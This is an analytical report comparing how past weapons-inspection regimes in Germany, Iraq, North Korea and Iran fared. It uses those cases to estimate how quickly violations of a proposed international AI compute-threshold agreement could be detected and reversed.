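On 3 April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions on its oil exports would stay until it complied. A UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled most of the inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear ones. Roberts considers the existing global treaties essential to the political will to impose such harsh terms.

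The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without discovering the weapons programme, and intelligence agencies missed most of it too. When the coalition began its air campaign in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than twenty. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks removing uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

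By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent in Iraq. The IAEA had removed the last weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994. Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995. Shortly afterwards Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected, which led to the disclosure of many more documents. UNSCOM demolished the main biological plant in 1996.

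Iraq kept few records of the weapons it destroyed on its own in 1991 because it wanted to hide how many it had owned, so it could not later prove that they were gone. Saddam also wanted Iran to fear that he still had some. In December 1998, after UNSCOM reported continued obstruction, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. No inspectors returned for almost four years. Soon after the bombing, reports emerged that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for its own eavesdropping, which made other Security Council members less willing to support a successor.

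After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the sites and interviewed the scientists. In its September 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and abandoned its plans for biological weapons by about 1996. It also judged that Saddam intended to start again once sanctions ended. The combination of defeat, sanctions and inspection had therefore worked, though it caused ordinary Iraqis terrible suffering.

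### North Korea: sanctions five days after the test

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. By July 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and on 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty.

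In May 1993 the Security Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China abstained. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it in return for talks with the United States. A year later it removed some 8,000 fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared a sanctions resolution and studied an air strike on the site. American commanders expected a strike to start a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul. A visit by former president Jimmy Carter opened the way to a deal instead.

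Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme under inspection. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, and a consortium paid for mostly by South Korea and Japan was to build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. As a result, North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and two unfinished reactors, both larger than the one it had been running, decayed until they were useless.

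The deal did not reveal what North Korea had done before 1992, and it left the rest of the country largely uninspected. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It claimed to need only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

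The United States was about to invade Iraq, China opposed sanctions, and for more than three years the UN Security Council only expressed concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. Six-nation talks produced a statement of principles in September 2005. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device, and five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. China now accepted a ban on arms and luxury goods, but not measures that might bring down the government of neighbouring North Korea.

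North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests, and each led to further sanctions. Those imposed in 2016 and 2017 banned most of its exports and probably did serious economic damage. But North Korea already had nuclear weapons by then, and outside estimates now put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. In March 2024, Russia, which had begun buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

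### Iran: a working deal and its collapse

In August 2002 an exile group revealed two undeclared Iranian sites, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons need about 90%. European negotiators twice got Iran to suspend enrichment temporarily, but Iran resumed the work. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed when Iran refused to halt the activities the Council had named (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The first sanctions came in December of that year, 52 months after the disclosure.

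Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions up to 2010, partly because they could weaken each draft first. American and European measures against Iranian oil in 2012 then cut exports by about half. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it and accept closer inspection for many years. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and dismantled two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return the powers lifted most sanctions, subject to a snapback clause.

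The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that they did not cover missiles. The remaining parties could not make the United States reverse its decision. European companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market. European governments created a payment channel to protect trade, but it completed only one transaction. Fourteen months after the American exit, Iran exceeded the deal's limit on its stock of enriched uranium. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60%.

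Inspection weakened as the deal broke down. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the deal in June 2022. The agency therefore lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and it does not expect to be able to reconstruct that record. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer rule out that Iran had moved spare centrifuges elsewhere.

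### What inspectors could establish after the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, under which inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that the air campaign destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

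The bombing left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. That would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It fits into a few dozen small cylinders, which a lorry can carry. The agency thinks about half was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance.

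The IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is. Iran had declared the plant, and the agency had arranged a first visit in June 2025 but cancelled it when the attacks began. Iran has told the agency that this plant was attacked too.

Attempts to restore inspection failed repeatedly. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then agreed new procedures with the IAEA in Cairo in September. Snapback then restored the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010. Iran cancelled the Cairo procedures on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, in Arabic), but the government survived and did not soften its position on inspectors.

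A truce in April led to a memorandum between Washington and Tehran in June, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to return, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By July the two countries were striking each other again. On 9 September, 454 days after the finding, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among the opponents. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the Western sponsors described this as a mandatory step that the Board had put off for more than a year to give Iran another chance.

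The referral has had little effect so far. When the Council met on the subject in October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before June 2025, inspectors worked in Iran almost every day.

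Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. It told the IAEA in February that normal inspection had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Western governments reply that there is no longer any technical reason to keep inspectors away. Iranian officials also point out that one attack came a day after a finding by the IAEA's Board. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that the 2026 war likewise began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. A government that expects to be bombed after an inspection report has a reason to refuse inspection, even if it may also be hiding something, though the timing does not prove that the agency helped to choose targets. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that on 29 November Iran's nuclear chief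 said the agency could not demand access while it refused to condemn the strikes.

In his report of 13 November, Grossi said the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This is not evidence of a bomb programme. Grossi had said in October that nothing indicated an attempt to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, but he made that judgement without access to them.

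### Timing, unity and the loss of inspectors

| Programme | First strong evidence | Main collective decision | Interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Findings of the general inspection, early 1925 | League condemnation, April 1935 | 10 years | Full rearmament |
| Iraq | Hidden enrichment equipment, June 1991 | Disarmament terms, April 1991 | Decision came first | Disarmed by about 1996, confirmed in 2004 |
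| North Korea | Plutonium discrepancy, July 1992 | Nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 14 years | Nuclear arsenal |
| Iran | Undeclared sites, August 2002 | Sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months | Limits kept from 2016 to 2019; uranium unaccounted for in 2026 |

Judging by the table, pressure works better before the weapon exists. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it gave up its programme, and neither did Iran when it accepted the limits of 2015. Pressure has not made North Korea surrender any bombs since its first test. South Africa dismantled six bombs around 1990, but by its own choice, when the threats it had built them against were receding and its political system was about to change. Using force against a state that has the weapon is also far more dangerous, so enforcers have fewer options by the time the violation is undeniable.

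Early evidence did not help much by itself. The other parties had fourteen years' notice in North Korea's case and about ten in Germany's, but in both cases at least one power whose help was essential had another priority. China feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb, and Britain wanted a limit on the German navy. The Security Council was able to agree on sanctions within five days of North Korea's 2006 test because the test had ended any dispute about the facts and, probably, because sanctions no longer risked provoking the step that China wanted to avoid.

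Violators have generally made concessions when the major powers were united against them, as with Iraq in 1991 and Iran from 2006 to 2015. The deal with Iran unravelled after one of the powers that negotiated it withdrew. But Iraq did not resume its programmes even though the Security Council was badly divided over it by 1998, because sanctions still limited its access to money and imports. The major powers also find it easier to agree on pressing a weak or defeated state, so their unity may partly be a sign that the case was easy.

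In all four cases, inspectors lost access or cooperation each time the enforcers applied a heavy penalty. German officials stopped cooperating with inspectors after the occupation of the Ruhr, Iraq kept them out after the bombing of 1998, North Korea expelled them after oil deliveries stopped, and Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes of 2025. The penalties were not the only cause, because the violators had already been obstructing inspection. But a state that punishes a violation should expect to know less afterwards, so it needs to decide in advance what it will treat as proof of compliance. Iraq disarmed without such a standard in place, and doing so brought it no relief from sanctions or war.

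Force and inspection also removed different things. Inspectors in Germany and Iraq could follow records, interview engineers and return to a site, and in Iraq they found nuclear facilities that the attackers had not known about. Neither force nor inspection removed the technical knowledge. German designers kept working on submarines abroad, Iraqi scientists kept their expertise until 2003, and Iran can presumably still build centrifuges.

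### Do preventive strikes work?

A preventive strike aims to destroy a weapons programme before it can produce a weapon. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. The earliest attacks were Allied operations against the German programme in the Second World War. Most of the later ones hit Iraq or Iran, and some sites were attacked several times, so the record covers very few separate programmes.

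Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other government might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation and international condemnation did not explain which states held back, although the American decision not to strike North Korea's Yongbyon facilities in 1994 shows that retaliation can still matter in a single case.

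Their result affects how to interpret the success rate. If attackers choose the governments they consider most dangerous, those governments are probably also the most determined to rebuild, so strikes will look less effective than they would against an average programme. Attackers also choose targets they think they can destroy, which makes strikes look more effective. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examine whether bombing affects proliferation at all, and any answer depends on a guess about what the target would have done if it had not been attacked.

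Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known example, and both sides of the debate cite it. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has written that neither Iraq's programme nor Syria's ever fully resumed after Israel bombed it. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best, citing three scholars who found that the raid convinced Iraq's leaders that they needed their own deterrent. An *International Security* article summarised by Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the attack set off a far more focused effort, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon by 1991.

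Critics of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor have the better evidence on what followed, because Iraq did launch a large secret enrichment programme afterwards. But they cannot show that Iraq would have gone another decade without a bomb if the raid had not happened. Defeat in the war over Kuwait, followed by inspections with access to almost any site, finally ended the programme. Defenders of the raid can fairly answer that it helped keep Iraq non-nuclear until then, although nobody planned it that way.

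Syria is the strongest case for military strikes. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building near Deir ez-Zor with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and within four years it was in a civil war. The programme depended on one building and a foreign supplier, so losing the building set it back a long way. The Belfer Center summary warns against equating such a strike with one on a state that is mastering every stage from uranium processing to enrichment. Iran was clearly such a state when it was struck in 2025.

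Before the bombing of June 2025, American intelligence analysts thought Iran could build a weapon in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards they put the time at nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate, according to unnamed sources cited by Ynet. These rough estimates imply that the 2025 bombing added three to nine months. The 2015 nuclear deal had added about nine months to the enrichment stage alone, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying. The two figures measure different things, but they give no reason to think that bombing gained more time than diplomacy had.

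Estimates of how soon Iran could build a weapon don't predict when it will. Well over a year after the first strikes, no public evidence shows that Iran has one. It may have decided against building one, or it may fear that a new attempt would bring another attack. Strikes are also defended as a way to deter other countries. The strategist Matthew Kroenig contends that leaders elsewhere will now expect a secret programme to end in a confrontation with the American military, according to The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, which disputes his argument. Before the attack, American intelligence had consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argues that the strikes instead gave it a stronger reason to start.

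A simple calculation shows how much depends on which of them is right. Suppose a government needs b years to build a bomb once it decides to, and that each year there is a chance h that it decides. The chance that it has a bomb within H years is then

1 − (1 − h)^(H − b).

The numbers below are invented and use a period of ten years.

| Situation | Time to build (b) | Yearly chance of deciding (h) | Chance of a bomb within ten years |
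|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 6 months | 10% | 63% |
| Strike adds six months, motive unchanged | 1 year | 10% | 61% |
| Strike adds six months, motive doubles | 1 year | 20% | 87% |
| Strike adds six months, motive halves | 1 year | 5% | 37% |
| Strike adds five years, motive doubles | 5.5 years | 20% | 63% |

A six-month delay hardly matters on its own, because a rise in the yearly chance from 10% to about 10.5% would cancel it. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the strike frightens the government or convinces it that it needs a bomb. A five-year delay can make up for a doubled motive, so a strike on a single reactor early in a programme is easier to justify than one on a mature industry with spare parts and a hidden stock. The formula assumes that the attacker strikes only once and that the motive stays constant afterwards, and neither is likely to be true.

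There is little evidence about Iran's motive. In July 2026 American analysts judged that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). But a government can refuse concessions without deciding to build a bomb, and Iran's leaders still deny wanting one.

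If a single strike delays a programme by only months, the attacker must be ready to strike again. Trump said in September that the United States might soon hit Pickaxe, a fortified mountain site near Natanz, and claimed to know "everybody that's moving" there. Repeated strikes can hold a programme back for as long as the attacker finds the right targets in time and can withstand the fighting that follows. The 1991 air campaign against Iraq shows how many targets an attacker can miss without inspectors on the ground.

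## How soon would a violation of an AI agreement be noticed?

Iran needed years to build its enrichment plants, and for most of that time inspectors could measure the uranium inside them. A state may need far less time to break an AI agreement. How soon the other parties notice depends on how it does so. It could break the agreement openly, by announcing a prohibited training run or expelling inspectors. It could train the model secretly, either in a data centre it has declared to the other parties or in an undeclared one. It could also keep every run below the compute threshold and reach the prohibited capability with better algorithms.

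The other parties would notice an open violation the same day. Mauricio Baker and his co-authors, most at the research organisation RAND, write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the parties could also presume a serious violation when a state merely refuses to cooperate with verification, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Detecting a secret violation uses up part of the breakout time, which varies enormously.

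### How fast could a prohibited run finish?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of computation. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the strictest, while another proposal sets 10²⁵ and two set 10²⁷. The table shows how long a run of each size would take on H100 chips running at half their maximum speed.

| Number of H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
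|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

These are minimum times for the run alone. Large clusters waste some of their capacity, and developers need time for experiments beforehand and further training afterwards. Baker and colleagues note that frontier development tends to take several months. Even so, if the violator already had a big data centre, the other parties would have almost no time to notice a run before it crossed a strict threshold. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. At half speed it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under half an hour and 10²⁷ in about 16 days.

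A looser threshold would give the parties more warning, but it would let everyone train much more capable models legally. Scher and Thiergart propose a demanding standard for verification. It should make cheating many times harder, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. A 23-day run would then take more than six years.

### Misusing a declared data centre

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, organisations report which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and a verifier checks the reports. A violator could lie about a run, leave a run or a whole cluster out of its reports, or report a run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks the rules. It will presumably choose whichever option the verifier is least likely to catch, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

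The scheme has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all these forms of cheating by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What a chip has been running, from its own logs | Existing chips may not be secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
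| Sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared work accounts for | Checking needs separate clusters that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an insider knows about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden site | Other parties cannot easily check the evidence |

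Several layers of detection are much more likely to catch a violation than one. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching it, at least one would do so 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). In practice the layers are only partly independent, because a government that can tamper with sensors can probably also intimidate witnesses.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in, but that secure chips that report their own location were at least two years away. Violators will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as unfinished.

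Occasional inspections would usually miss a short training run. If inspectors visit once every 90 days, the chance of a visit during a 23-day run is about 26%, and during a 2.3-day run it is under 3%. Inspectors could still discover the run later from records, but the model would already exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest continuous monitoring with security cameras where visits might be too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used.

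A data centre could also account for its *chip-hours* (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) to show that too few are unexplained for a prohibited run to have taken place. H100 chips running at half their peak speed need about 556,000 chip-hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 7.7% of the chip-hours available from 10,000 chips in a 30-day month, but only 0.8% of those available from 100,000 chips. At the larger site, a 1% error in the accounts would be enough to hide the run.

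Baker and colleagues designed their layers for larger violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the limit in the draft treaty. A system that reliably catches violations of that size could still miss the smallest runs that the treaty bans.

### Finding an undeclared data centre

The taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten divides the task of controlling all computing capacity above the threshold into three problems:

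- preventing violations at the facilities that inspectors already monitor ("escape from the control regime")
- bringing every newly made chip under monitoring ("uncontrolled resource acquisition")
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared ("hidden capacity").

Most existing proposals concentrate on the monitored facilities.

As algorithms improve, the parties would have to lower the threshold, which affects the three problems differently. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive as more sites matter, but it remains possible because inspectors check each chip individually. They can also follow new chips from the few factories that make them. Enforcement fails first at finding hidden capacity. Each time the threshold falls, inspectors must look for smaller facilities, which resemble ordinary commercial buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them. They also have many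 more places to check. One estimate cited in the paper is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts (MW), and between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

Satellites can reliably find facilities down to about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from a single test, in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The evidence is therefore thin, and intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

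A facility just too small for satellites to find would take about six years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but only a little over two days to perform 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help a good deal in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, while enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ would depend on tracking chips and on human sources.

Public sources already reveal a lot about who owns AI chips, but less about where the chips are. The taxonomy uses figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them and located the facilities holding 15%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. The 15% and 44% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of computing power, and large sites tend to have the newest and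 fastest chips.

A chip without a known owner is not necessarily hidden. Many of the remaining owners are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If one state somehow had all million chips and each matched an H100, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days.

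Commercial sites are also easier to find than secret ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says researchers first learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then study them using satellite images and documents. A government running a secret project would try to avoid leaving such leads. Once researchers know where to look, they can learn a good deal from abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. But researchers cannot tell from a data centre's size what it is being used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

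Others are more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposed US-China deal called Plan A, report that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

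But whether 1% is a small amount depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and 200,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a day. A secret project of that size may be tolerable if the parties mainly fear falling behind a rival and the open projects are much larger. But it is far too big if they fear that a model above the threshold is dangerous in itself. In that case the open projects have to stop too, so the secret project no longer has to keep pace with anyone.

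Human sources could help most in finding hidden sites. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom may talk. They also expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread. That is plausible for a democracy, but the parties should probably count on fewer whistleblowers in a state that can punish informants and their families.

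### Better algorithms below the threshold

If a new algorithm lets a state reach the forbidden capability with a training run below the threshold, inspectors at its data centre will find a legal run. The algorithm takes up almost no physical space, and its inventors may not realise at first how much it changes. The other parties might learn about the capability only when somebody tests or uses the resulting model.

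How soon this becomes a problem depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several measurements, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher one. The last column of the table below shows how long the computation needed would take to fall by a factor of 100 at each rate. That factor is the gap between the two thresholds in the draft treaty.

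| Measurement | Yearly improvement | Time to a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for hardware | 3.22 times | 4 years |
| Computation for the main training run, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 4.7 years |
| Higher estimate for modern models | 6 times | 2.6 years |
| Only the gains that do not depend on the size of the run | 1.09 times | About 50 years |

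Even the first of these estimates is very uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from a 1.54-fold to a 6.75-fold reduction a year, so a hundredfold reduction could take from about two and a half to eleven years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less computation. It found reductions of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable.

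The last row of the table is the best reason to think that thresholds may remain useful for longer. Most of the measured progress comes from changes that help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this with small models and measured a gain of only about 8 times over an older design, compared with a published estimate of 22,000 times over a decade for the whole field. If the pattern holds, a state with a small cluster benefits much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments used performance levels corresponding to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the draft treaty's lower threshold. It is not yet known whether gains between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are closer to 8 times or to 22,000 times.

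Progress is also uneven. In the same study, the switch from that older design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. A threshold might therefore work for years and then become obsolete within months. The parties should not rely on an average rate of progress to decide when to revise it.

Better algorithms also make secret sites harder to find. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today and algorithms become 3.22 times more efficient each year, the same run will need 10,000 in about two years, which is around the smallest number that satellites can detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

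### A timeline for an undeclared site

If a state started building a data centre that it should have declared, construction would take about four months at the pace of the fastest build so far, or 12 months on the fastest schedule that Finke reports for a planned gigawatt site. The 12-month figure is ambitious, since GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. If training takes another three months, the breakout time is 7 months for the fast build and 15 for the gigawatt site.

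No AI treaty exists to show how long the response would take. Assume that the other parties notice the site two months after work begins, need one month to inspect it and one to act, and take D months to decide. They can act in time only if

2 + 1 + D + 1 < 7, so D < 3 (fast build)

2 + 1 + D + 1 < 15, so D < 11 (gigawatt site).

Past decisions have been much faster and much slower than this. The UN Security Council acted five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, but the IAEA's board took 454 days, about 15 months, to refer Iran to the Council. At the board's pace, the response would take 19 months, and the violator would finish its run at the gigawatt site four months before the others acted.

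The time left for a decision also depends heavily on how early the others notice the site. If they notice it only when it starts operating, D has to be under one month in both cases. Epoch AI can get low-resolution satellite images of a site roughly every three days, weather permitting, so a large building should not stay unnoticed for long if someone is already watching the area. Its researchers assume that a site starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, unless the cooling or power equipment is late. That is longer than the entire fastest build, so analysts who rely on normal construction times could badly overestimate how long they have when a government is rushing to finish.

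A notice period could give some warning when a state intends to leave the agreement legally. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. He argues that members may need to leave quickly if an outsider starts building a rival data centre, and four months matches the fastest build time. But a short notice period also gives the remaining members little time to respond. If the rules let the departing state prepare sites during those four months, it could start training on the day its withdrawal takes effect. A longer period for members that already have large data centres would reduce this problem, though those states are the most likely to insist on an easy exit.

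### What does a delay cost?

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, doubles every four months. In a year it doubles three times, so it grows by a factor of

2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8.

Over the 454 days that the board took with Iran, it would grow about thirteenfold.

The eightfold figure compares the length of tasks that systems can complete, so it is only a rough guide to the violator's advantage, which also depends on how the violator uses its system and on other states' defences. The pace of improvement also depends on an industry that keeps buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that *effective compute*, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the result down.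 A violator with a fixed number of hidden chips would gain only from better algorithms, so its effective compute would grow about threefold a year. It might progress faster if its models could do much of the research themselves.

A violation by the leading country would also leave the other parties less time to respond. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap persisted and China broke the agreement while the United States complied, China would at first be catching up with what the United States already had. A violation by the United States would widen the gap immediately. The leader is also the state the other parties would find hardest to pressure.

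### Which violations leave time to respond?

The other parties have the best chance of catching a violation in time if it involves a large new site, because construction takes months and is visible to satellites. They still have to notice it early and decide how to respond within weeks or a few months. A small hidden site may never be noticed, but under a loose threshold it needs years to finish a prohibited training run, and an insider may reveal it in that time.

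Continuous monitoring at a declared data centre could reveal a prohibited run within hours, but this helps only if someone on site can cut the power or the chips can stop the run automatically. If a council has to discuss the evidence first, the run will usually cross a strict threshold before the council's first meeting.

As algorithms improve, the parties may have years to act, but no single event forces them to. They would have to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and test what models the agreement allows can do.

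Other governments would have the least time to respond to an open violation at an existing large data centre. If a state with a site like Colossus 2 sent the inspectors home, everyone would know the same day. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the state could finish the prohibited training run before other governments had spoken to one another. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have about two weeks, or a few months if the state still had to prepare the run.

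## What could the other parties do after a violation involving AI?

After a violation, the other parties can switch off or remove chips and stop a training run that is still going. They cannot take back copied weights, published methods or the skills of the people who did the work, so how much they can reverse depends on how far the violator has got before they act.

### Reversal at each stage of a violation

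| Stage | What full reversal requires | What the violator probably keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Cancelling the site and giving up the chips meant for it | Designs, suppliers and money |
| Under way | Stopping the run and deleting its saved copies | Experience, and any saved copy it hides |
| Finished | Deleting the weights | The training method, and any hidden copy |
| Copied | Finding and deleting every copy | At least one copy |
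| Deployed | Undoing what the model has already done as well | Discoveries, software or weapon designs |

A violator can resume a training run after the other parties stop it, because developers save the state of a run at intervals so that they can restart it after a fault. If the other parties cut the power when a run is 80% complete, the violator can load the last saved copy at another site and finish the remaining 20%. To prevent this, the other parties need to obtain the saved copies or take enough chips to make a restart impractical.

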